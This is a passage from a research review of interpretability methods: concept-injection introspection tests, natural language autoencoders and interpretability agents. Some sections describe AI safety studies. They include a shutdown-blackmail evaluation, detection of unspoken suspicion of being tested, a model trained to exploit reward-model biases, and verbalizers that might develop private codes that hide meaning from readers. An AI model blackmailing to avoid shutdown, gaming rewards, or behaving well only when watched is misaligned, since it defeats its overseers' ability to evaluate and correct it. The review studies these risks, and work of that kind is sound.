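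No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so a "yes" with the right concept is strong evidence of an injection. A "no" is much weaker evidence that there was no injection, because the model correctly reports only about 20% of them. In 200 trials, half with injections, it would miss or misreport about 80. If it denied all of these, 80 of its 180 denials would be wrong. The 20% rate was also measured at the layer and strength that worked best, with the layer roughly two thirds of the way through the network.

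In one strange failure, the model denied noticing an injection of "ocean" but added that the ocean remained calm. In another, after a late-layer injection of "amphitheaters", the model started to deny noticing anything, broke off when the word appeared in its text, and then correctly reported the injection. Lindsey didn't count that as a success, because the model could have found the evidence in its own output.

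He also checked whether the injections made the model more agreeable, and found that they didn't increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions. The model also didn't seem to claim detections just to get a chance to mention the concept, because it still detected 18% of injections when it was invited to talk about any concept after answering "no". A vaguer question worked much less well. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 42% of injection trials and 20% of ordinary ones, and only two of the 50 injection trials suggested real awareness of the concept.

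Even the successful reports contain claims that nobody has checked. In one example, the model described an injected "all caps" vector as overly intense and unnatural. The experiment supports the model's claims that something was there and that it concerned loudness, but the rest of the description may be confabulation.

### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Larger replications on open models suggest that detecting an injection and identifying it are separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but correctly named at most 14%. For Llama, the highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and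 50 for Llama.

Wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Replacing the "Ok" in the model's earlier reply with the injected word raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. The models also named the concept much less often when the injection stopped before they began to answer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect a disturbance, but name the concept correctly mostly because the injection pushes them to talk about it.

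Their controls also show that the detection result is fragile. At many injection layers, the models answered "yes" just as often when asked whether *another* model had received a thought. In one of the better settings, Qwen still answered "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate for real injections was higher than both, so a bias towards "yes" can't fully explain the result in that setting, but the original control alone would not have revealed the bias.

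The answers can also hide information. When these models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more than in control trials, and later layers suppressed the difference. The prompt also affects accuracy. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that giving Llama-70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, while the same change raised Qwen-32B's accuracy. Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues studied several open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In a summary of that work, Macar reports that the ability is absent before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant.

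Singh and colleagues tested whether models that report injections are detecting the injection itself or just an unusual internal state. Lindsey's results can't distinguish these, because "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were always true together in his trials. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even after instructions that explained the difference. This fits a mechanism that Lindsey had himself suggested, a general detector of unusual states.

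They also argue that better scores wouldn't settle the matter. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activation grew too long. The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, but few people would say that the rule represents its own state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more optimistic. Its experiments varied the position of an injection while keeping the visible text the same, and the results suggest that the model processes information about its state, and regulates whether to express it, before answering. Whether or not this counts as "introspection", explaining an activation requires knowing its content, and the reports are least reliable about content.

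### Which states a model can report

A model may also fail to report a state that affects its behaviour. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and remained decodable at the point where the answer formed. The model could learn to name the state without error. But only one way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, and the difference was 2.2 percentage points.

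*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study by Gurnee and colleagues that Anthropic published in July 2026, offers an account of what makes the difference. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience which holds that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many processes at once. They looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

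$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which is how a small change to the activation at position $t$ changes the last activation at the same or a later position $t'$, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts. Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that produces the logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the direction for "soccer" tends to make the model more likely to say "soccer", now or later. They call the set of activations that one can build from a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer, the *J-space*.

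In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered, and replacing the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction changed the answer to "Rugby". They then made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same magnitude. When they stopped the remainder from re-entering the J-space in later layers, its effect disappeared.

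This is partly true by construction, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. Comparing how the model reports information with how it uses it is more revealing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model's report depended on an internal state, but a different state, or at least a different part of the activation, controlled which language it wrote in.

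Sometimes the information isn't in the J-space until someone asks for it. When the model continued a text with lines of even length, it broke them in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens while the model read the text. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't move the line breaks.

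Asking a model about its internal state can change that state. *Don't Ask* (2026) found this with numerical ratings. Steering a model along emotional directions changed its ratings in the expected way, so the ratings passed a test of grounding, but the rating question itself disturbed the states. A rating might therefore correctly describe the model's state while it answers but be wrong about its state earlier in the conversation.

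Reports that come from the J-space may also fail Lindsey's fourth condition. If a report comes from a direction that makes a word more likely, it may be the kind of direct translation into language that he wanted to exclude. There is some evidence against the simplest version of this concern. Injecting "lightning" into the user's question made the model name lightning only when its reply reached the point of saying what it had detected. But Gurnee and colleagues had already written into that reply that the model had detected something, so the result is evidence about how the model names a concept, not about whether it notices one.

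The lens covers only concepts with a single-token name, lists them without showing how they relate, and sometimes gives readouts that nobody can interpret. A model could still report a state that doesn't appear in the lens.

### States that nobody put there

Injecting a vector into a model's activations provides a ground truth for its reports, because the experimenter knows what was added. This ground truth is approximate, since the vector for "bread" may also represent other things. When Lindsey injected random vectors, which have no known meaning, Opus 4.1 still occasionally reported a thought, but he could not check its description of the thought.

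When a state arises naturally, we have no record of what it represents. The usual evidence that it represents bread, for example, would come from a probe, an autoencoder or the Jacobian lens, and each can be wrong. If the model's report disagrees with the probe, we don't know which to believe.

In the workspace study, Sonnet 4.5's most likely answer was "elephant" when nothing had been injected but a claim of a detection was already written into its reply. This answer may have been a correct report of a state that nobody had planned, though a scorer would normally mark it as a confabulation, because "elephant" was also among the top lens readouts while the model was still reading the question. Qwen's "apple" looks more like a real confabulation. When Lederman and Mahowald gave Qwen the same prompt without an injection, the probability of "apple" did not rise above 0.014% in any layer.

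Natural states may also be harder to notice than injected ones. An injected concept is unrelated to the conversation, and a general mechanism for detecting anomalies would pick up that mismatch. A model thinking about bread because the user asked for a bread recipe has no such mismatch to detect, and neither does a model with a stable habit of favouring one kind of answer. A high score on injections is therefore weak evidence that a model can report its ordinary states accurately, and a low score doesn't show that it can't.

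One way around this is to alter a natural state instead of adding a foreign one, as in the swap from "Soccer" to "Rugby". This tests grounding for something the model chose itself, but so far mainly for states that a single word can name. Lindsey also forced Opus 4.1 to say an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. It usually called the word an accident. If he injected "bread" into the activations before the forced word, the model more often said that it had meant to say it, and made up a reason. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" afterwards, didn't have this effect. The model seems to check its earlier activations without being told to, which is evidence that it uses them outside questions about introspection. The invented reasons also show that a grounded answer can come with an ungrounded explanation.

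A third option is to train a known disposition into a model. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, and the models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from general knowledge. But Singh and colleagues note that a model could have stored facts about its preferences during training and recalled them later, without observing the process that produces its choices. To test this, researchers could alter the preference inside the trained model, confirm that its choices change, and see whether its description changes too.

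## Translating activations into text

Asking a model about its own state can change that state, and the model can often guess an answer from the conversation. Researchers can instead copy an activation from the target model, without disturbing it, and give the copy to a *verbalizer*, a language model trained to turn activations into text. But the verbalizer can also produce fluent guesses to fill gaps in what it reads from the activation.

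### Training on known answers

In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a verbalizer on questions whose answers they knew from the target's prompt. For example, a prompt might tell an assistant to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The verbalizer would receive activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer would be that it presents paradoxes. Karvonen and colleagues (2025) called such models *activation oracles* and found that the models answered better if they had first learned to recover text from activations.

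This training requires facts about an activation that researchers already know, and a question can give away its answer. An oracle asked whether the target thinks the user is Russian can guess the answer from the wording. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by up to 10%. When asked to explain the target's answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. The minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse.

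### From an activation to text and back

The study's main proposal, the *natural language autoencoder* or NLA, needs no questions or known answers. It pairs the verbalizer with a *reconstructor*, a second language model that estimates the original activation from the verbalizer's text. If the estimate is close to the original, the text must have carried a lot of information about the activation.

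The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt to describe an activation, which is inserted into the prompt in place of one token. It then writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the passages, and a final linear step turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

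At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never seen a middle-layer activation in place of a token, so training begins with a *warm start*. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 text snippets cut off at random points and asked it to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cutoff. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the target's activation at the cutoff, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. The verbalizer's style and vocabulary therefore come from another model's guesses about what the target was doing.

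Reinforcement learning follows the warm start. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of each activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. Training makes the explanations with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely, while adjusting the reconstructor to reduce those errors. A penalty grows as the verbalizer's word probabilities drift from those it had after the warm start. The reconstruction goal doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs without a warm start, the explanations turned into gibberish while reconstruction kept improving.

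Leaving out the penalty, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's text, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The usual score is the *fraction of variance explained*,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

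Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to that average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs (0.92, 0.38) for the first and (0.38, 0.92) for the second, each squared error is 0.08² + 0.38² ≈ 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.6 to 0.8, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 after a typical warm start. Their explanations also became more informative on five tests with known answers, although some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests are useful for comparing NLAs but can't show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the text.

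### Editing an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations describe something that affects the target's output. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation of the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break.

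When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The edit might have worked just by making the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation led to more odd answers than adding a random vector did, even though the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

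A verbalizer and a reconstructor that train together could also develop a private code, in which the text doesn't mean what a reader would take it to mean. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their passages, and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly in each test, and the drop didn't grow during training, which is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. Compressing an explanation to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but it also removed information.

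Reconstruction that still works after translation is weaker evidence against a code made of false claims. Suppose a verbalizer always calls the user Norwegian when the text is about boats. A French translation would preserve this claim, so the reconstructor could still infer from it that the text is about boats. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in toy models trained on template stories and marketplace scenes. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction depended on false wording. That wording had little effect on a separately trained reconstructor, which still responded to true claims. NLA training can therefore produce such codes, and testing with a separately trained reconstructor would be useful for large NLAs too.

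### How much of the text is false

NLA explanations are often wrong about the text the target was processing. For example, an explanation from the Opus 4.6 NLA for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check such claims against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations, and most false claims were related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the explanations of nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

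*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A DeepSeek model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. In a separate test, it had to pick the text's real continuation from ten candidates using only the explanation.

| Target | Claims the source contradicts or doesn't support | Right continuation picked |
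|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 99% |

Some of the unsupported claims may be true. The figures also depend on one model's judgement and leave out claims about the target's hidden computation, which can't be checked against the source text. Even so, an explanation can be mostly wrong and still identify the text it came from. One source text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but a reader would learn that the text is about someone's real name, and might guess that the name ends in something like "ell".

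Anthropic found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. The two teams used different targets and judges, so it is unclear which result is more typical, but neither found that better reconstruction made the text more truthful. Lek and colleagues point out that the reward increases with any detail that helps the reconstructor, even a false one.

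For Gemma-3-12B, changing the reward reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% with the usual reward to 61%. The new reward measures how much the text helps a model remove noise added to the activation. An explanation then gets credit for ruling out possible activations, even if this doesn't change the best single guess.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague, so they did it only for the last 50 steps, which substantially improved the accuracy of the claims they could check. The accuracy of the other claims may not have improved, because the judge could reward only what it could verify.

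The reconstructor is not much help in finding false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims reliably. Dingeto replaced specific claims with false alternatives, using an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Only about 2% of 1,517 replacements made a noticeable difference to the reconstruction. The 2% figure is probably an undercount, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

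### Measuring suspicion that a model doesn't mention

False claims about the text are easy to check, but Anthropic mainly wants to use NLAs to find things that a model represents without saying, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could pass every safety evaluation and still cause harm in real use.

In one evaluation, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined without mentioning any suspicion, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can check that explanation directly, because there is no record of what the model believed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and checked whether their measure changed too.

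To get the measure, they took explanations for 50 random tokens of each response. A grading model counted the response as "aware" if at least one explanation referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. They then made three comparisons:

- *Tests and real use.* The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said that it suspected a test. Among 50 real coding sessions, the measure flagged two, and in both the user was designing evaluations.
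- *Steering.* They computed the difference between the activations for a prompt saying that the model was undergoing testing and those for a matched prompt. Adding this difference raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
- *Realistic rewrites.* Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

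The NLA measure may track a model's awareness of being tested, or something that changes with it, but it doesn't measure how often the model is aware. The percentage depends on how many explanations are sampled per response. If each explanation had an independent 1% chance of mentioning a test, 39% of responses would count as aware with 50 explanations each, but only 10% would with 10. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the measure only for comparisons. It can also miss awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, the model *said* that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected it, because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and 50 random ones usually missed the relevant passage.

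### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object to treating a good reconstruction as evidence that an explanation is right. Their argument has four premises:

1. An explanation is faithful if the role it gives an activation is the role the activation really plays in producing the output.
2. To rebuild an activation, a reconstructor only needs enough information to identify it.
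3. A text can identify an activation while leaving out its role or getting the role wrong.
4. A claim about the role therefore affects the score only through how it moves the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim is true.

They conclude that a high score isn't enough to show that the text is right about what an activation does. For example, an explanation might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If mentioning those words is enough to identify the activation, the part about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

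A tiny invented network shows that this can happen even with perfect reconstruction. The network adds two numbers, stores the sum in both of its hidden units, and outputs whatever is in the second unit. For the inputs 1 and 2, the activation is (3, 3) and the answer is 3. The reconstructor looks for a number in the text and writes it twice. (For simplicity, this example doesn't scale activations to length 1.)

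| Verbalizer's text | Rebuilt activation | Error | Predicted answer if we set the first unit to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The sum is 3, and the answer comes from the second unit." | (3, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| "The sum is 3." | (3, 3) | 0 | No prediction |
| "The sum is 3, and the answer comes from the first unit." | (3, 3) | 0 | 9 |

When we set the first unit to 9, the network still outputs 3, so the last text is false. But the same false sentence, with the right sum filled in, gives a perfect reconstruction for every pair of inputs. The FVE is 1, so further training has no error left to correct. Which unit the network reads depends on later weights, so it can't be determined from the numbers (3, 3). A verbalizer could get this information only from its own weights, which started as a copy of the target's.

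In a real NLA the reconstruction isn't perfect, so true claims about an activation's role might improve it. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, but Šekrst and Geld reply that every deleted claim was about the input text, so the experiment didn't test claims about roles. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims, as we would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right activation rather than truth.

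*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026, draft) tests the distinction on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. In each comparison, the reconstructor converted two texts into activations, and the text that produced the closer match to the original activation won. An activation's own explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed one claim in the explanation, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright" when the conversation was about trademarks. The original beat these altered versions only 60% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), which may be no better than chance. On average, changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, whereas substituting another activation's explanation increased it by about 24 degrees.

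However, the experiment assumes that the original explanation is true, which is doubtful given that 93% of the claims from Qwen2.5-7B's NLA lacked support in the source text. If the original claim was also false, the experiment compared two false claims. The 60% therefore isn't a reliable measure of how well a reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, but the tiny change in error shows that one claim has little effect on the score.

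Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 training steps, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less likely to mention a plausible method behind the target's answers to maths problems. They suggest that such information may be useful to an auditor but of little help in rebuilding the activation.

### What other evidence can add

Anthropic's researchers accept much of this. They note that the training goal doesn't require explanations to be faithful, and that a verbalizer could infer things that aren't in the activation. They recommend reading explanations for recurring themes and treating them as hypotheses to check with other methods.

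Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages. The researchers therefore suspected bad training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. In another case, the user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code execution tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate method that traces the influence of features supported this.

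The objection doesn't undermine these conclusions, because the evidence for them doesn't depend on the reconstruction score. The edits to explanations are harder to assess. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "reward" to "penalty" altered something that affects the model's choice. But they point out that what changed could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, and that the edit could work in any of these cases.

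The evidence on unspoken awareness only partly answers the objection. A state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks would also be stronger on evaluations than in real use, and weaker after a realistic rewrite. The steering result is more specific, because the added vector came from a prompt that explicitly mentioned testing. But it shows only that the verbalizer can recognise a state that researchers added, which may differ from whatever occurs naturally. The grading was also fairly lenient. "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, although a model could recognise the format of SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, without suspecting a test. Exam questions pasted in by real users would be a useful control, because they look artificial but aren't tests of the model.

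Šekrst and Geld argue that the advice to check explanations by other means fails where it matters most, because there is no independent record of a production model's hidden goals or deception. This seems slightly too strong, since one can still work out what the model should do if the explanation is right, then intervene to see whether it does. They propose a similar test, in which one edits the part of the text that describes an activation's role. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support that part. If it does change, the difference between the two reconstructions can be used to steer the model, and the resulting behaviour can be used to test the description. This could refute a wrong account of what an activation does, though it wouldn't reveal what the model believes.

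### Whose knowledge the text contains

Even a true statement from a verbalizer may not reveal anything about the target model. If an activation encodes that the text is about Japan, the verbalizer can add from its own training that the currency is the yen, whether or not the target model was representing the yen.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this with questions about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A verbalizer trained on LatentQA's data got 64% right on average from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The original Llama model also got 64% from the input text alone. With Ministral-8B, the verbalizer scored 61% and the model that read the text scored 68%. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text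 worked about as well as using the verbalizer on most tasks.

A verbalizer can therefore do well on these questions by inferring the input's content and using its own knowledge. The benchmark can't rule this out, though that doesn't prove it happens. Li and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which the verbalizer had knowledge that the target lacked, and found that it often made up answers from its own knowledge. They tested earlier verbalizers rather than NLAs, which have to describe whatever helps to rebuild the activation.

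Bazzani and Mossing found more encouraging evidence for NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age group of a blog's author, the historical period of a book, and the native language of a student writing in English. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of four to eight activations than when it read the text itself. The NLA made available information that the model couldn't report when asked directly.

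It is less clear that Qwen had already inferred attributes such as a writer's native language. Its activations might have preserved only clues from the writing, from which the verbalizer inferred the answer. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen, so the text contained clues that a more capable model could use. Bazzani and Mossing also cite *Would this change your answer?*, in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

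The two sources of knowledge are especially hard to separate when the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA for a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The NLA's explanations mentioned these biases even on general prompts, which helped auditing agents find the cause of the model's behaviour. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that model, so its own weights contained the same knowledge.

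The activations probably mattered too, because an NLA for a later layer didn't mention reward models. A better test would start the verbalizer from a version of Haiku that had never learned about the biases. Anthropic's NLAs seem to work well across different versions of a model, so this should be feasible. If the new verbalizer still described the biases, the information must have come from the target's activations.

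## AI agents that study another model

A verbalizer describes an activation without running experiments. An AI *agent*, meaning a language model that can run code and use the results to decide what to try next, can do more of what Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small. It can look at a component, guess what it does, intervene to test the guess, and revise it. Agents can also produce more explanations than people have time to check, so researchers often use another AI system to judge the explanations.

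### Observe, guess, intervene, revise

OpenAI used a language model to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but people had fixed the steps in advance. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early agent that designed its own experiments. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, MAIA used the results of each experiment to refine its hypotheses.

MAIA explained neurons and features one at a time. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) applied the same loop to circuits. Its agent, HyVE, receives an already located circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs, then works through the circuit's components one by one.

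One of their networks is the "x" counter described earlier, which outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its underlying model, HyVE studied the counter's first MLP in these steps:

1. *Observe.* It recorded the MLP's output for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were at most 0.07 apart.
2. *Guess.* It proposed that the MLP marks whether each token is an "x".
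3. *Intervene.* It replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with the output for another letter, and then did the reverse. If the guess was right, the network should have counted as though the letter had changed. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the two effects were about 0.97 and 0.99.
4. *Revise or accept.* HyVE accepted this guess. If the result had gone against it, HyVE would have made a new guess, knowing that the old one had failed. It gets three rounds for each component, and if none succeeds it keeps its latest guess as a tentative answer.

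HyVE then gives each component a role tag and a one-sentence description, and describes the whole circuit's task. It receives the list of possible tags only at this stage, so the list can't limit its earlier guesses.

### Circuits with known roles

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on a benchmark they call AgenticInterpBench. It contains 84 of the InterpBench networks, which their developers trained to follow known programs. The circuits have 163 components in total, and Khan and colleagues used the programs to work out a reference tag and description for each. There are five tags:

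- *Indicator*: an MLP that detects a property of the current token.
- *Mapper*: an MLP that transforms the value at each position.
- *Combiner*: an MLP that merges several earlier signals.
- *Aggregator*: an attention head that summarises several positions, for example as a count or a fraction.
- *Router*: an attention head that moves a token from one position to another.

The table shows how HyVE did with four underlying models.

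| Underlying model | Correct tags | Description score | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 attention heads, 32 are aggregators. An agent that called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%, without running any experiments. Qwen's 67% is barely above that. Claude's 79% is a real improvement, but it reduces the rule's errors by only about two fifths.

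A correct task description is also weak evidence that an agent understood the circuit, because the agent can often guess the task from the examples. HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks with the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed steps. Each agent described 76.7% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 of the 31 tasks and never loaded it in four.

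The description score is the best test of whether an agent worked out what the components do, and it is much lower.

### Taking the lower of two judges

Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare each description with the reference. Each judge gives 2 points if the description is correct, 1 if it is partly correct, and 0 if it is wrong. The benchmark takes the lower of the two scores for each description, averages these over all components, and divides by two. A score of 0.5 could therefore mean that half of the descriptions are correct and half are wrong, or that all are partly correct.

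Suppose one judge gives two descriptions marks of 2 and 1, and the other gives them 1 and 2. Averaging the marks would produce a score of 0.75, but taking the lower mark for each description produces 0.5. Khan and colleagues chose the stricter rule because they consider it worse to accept a false claim about a mechanism than to mark down an incomplete one. The rule also prevents a judge from raising its own model's score by giving it high marks.

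To check the judges, two graduate students rated the same kinds of output without knowing which model had written them. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often two raters agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If they agree 90% of the time and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.8. (For the three-point scale, they used a version that counts near misses as less serious.) On a sample covering all four models, the students agreed with each other at 0.83 on component descriptions and 0.96 on task descriptions. The lower of the students' scores agreed with the lower of the AI judges' scores at 0.76 and 0.80.

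This is good evidence that AI judges can tell whether a description matches a reference, but it isn't evidence that they could recognise a correct explanation without a reference, as they would have to for most components of a real language model.

### Where the agents go wrong

The agents were better at making guesses than at planning tests of them. On a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers rated how well each guess followed from the agent's own observations. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini each averaged 1.94 out of 2, and Qwen averaged 1.41. The human raters also scored the planned tests out of 2, giving GPT-5.4 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. They agreed less about the plans than about the descriptions (kappa was 0.37), so the smaller gaps may not reflect real differences between the agents.

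An agent's experiment can fail to test its hypothesis. In one example, a network detected spam keywords, and its first MLP checked each token against a list. The agent guessed instead that the MLP combined information from earlier tokens. It planned to alter the MLP's output at the spam words, remove one neuron, and see whether performance dropped. A drop would show that the MLP matters, but not that it uses earlier tokens.

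Agents can also fail because their code doesn't run. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code ended in an error, often an ordinary one such as an array of the wrong shape. As a result, it left more components without a supported hypothesis than Claude or Gemini did. These errors are probably the easiest part of the problem to fix, since better software tools would prevent many of them.

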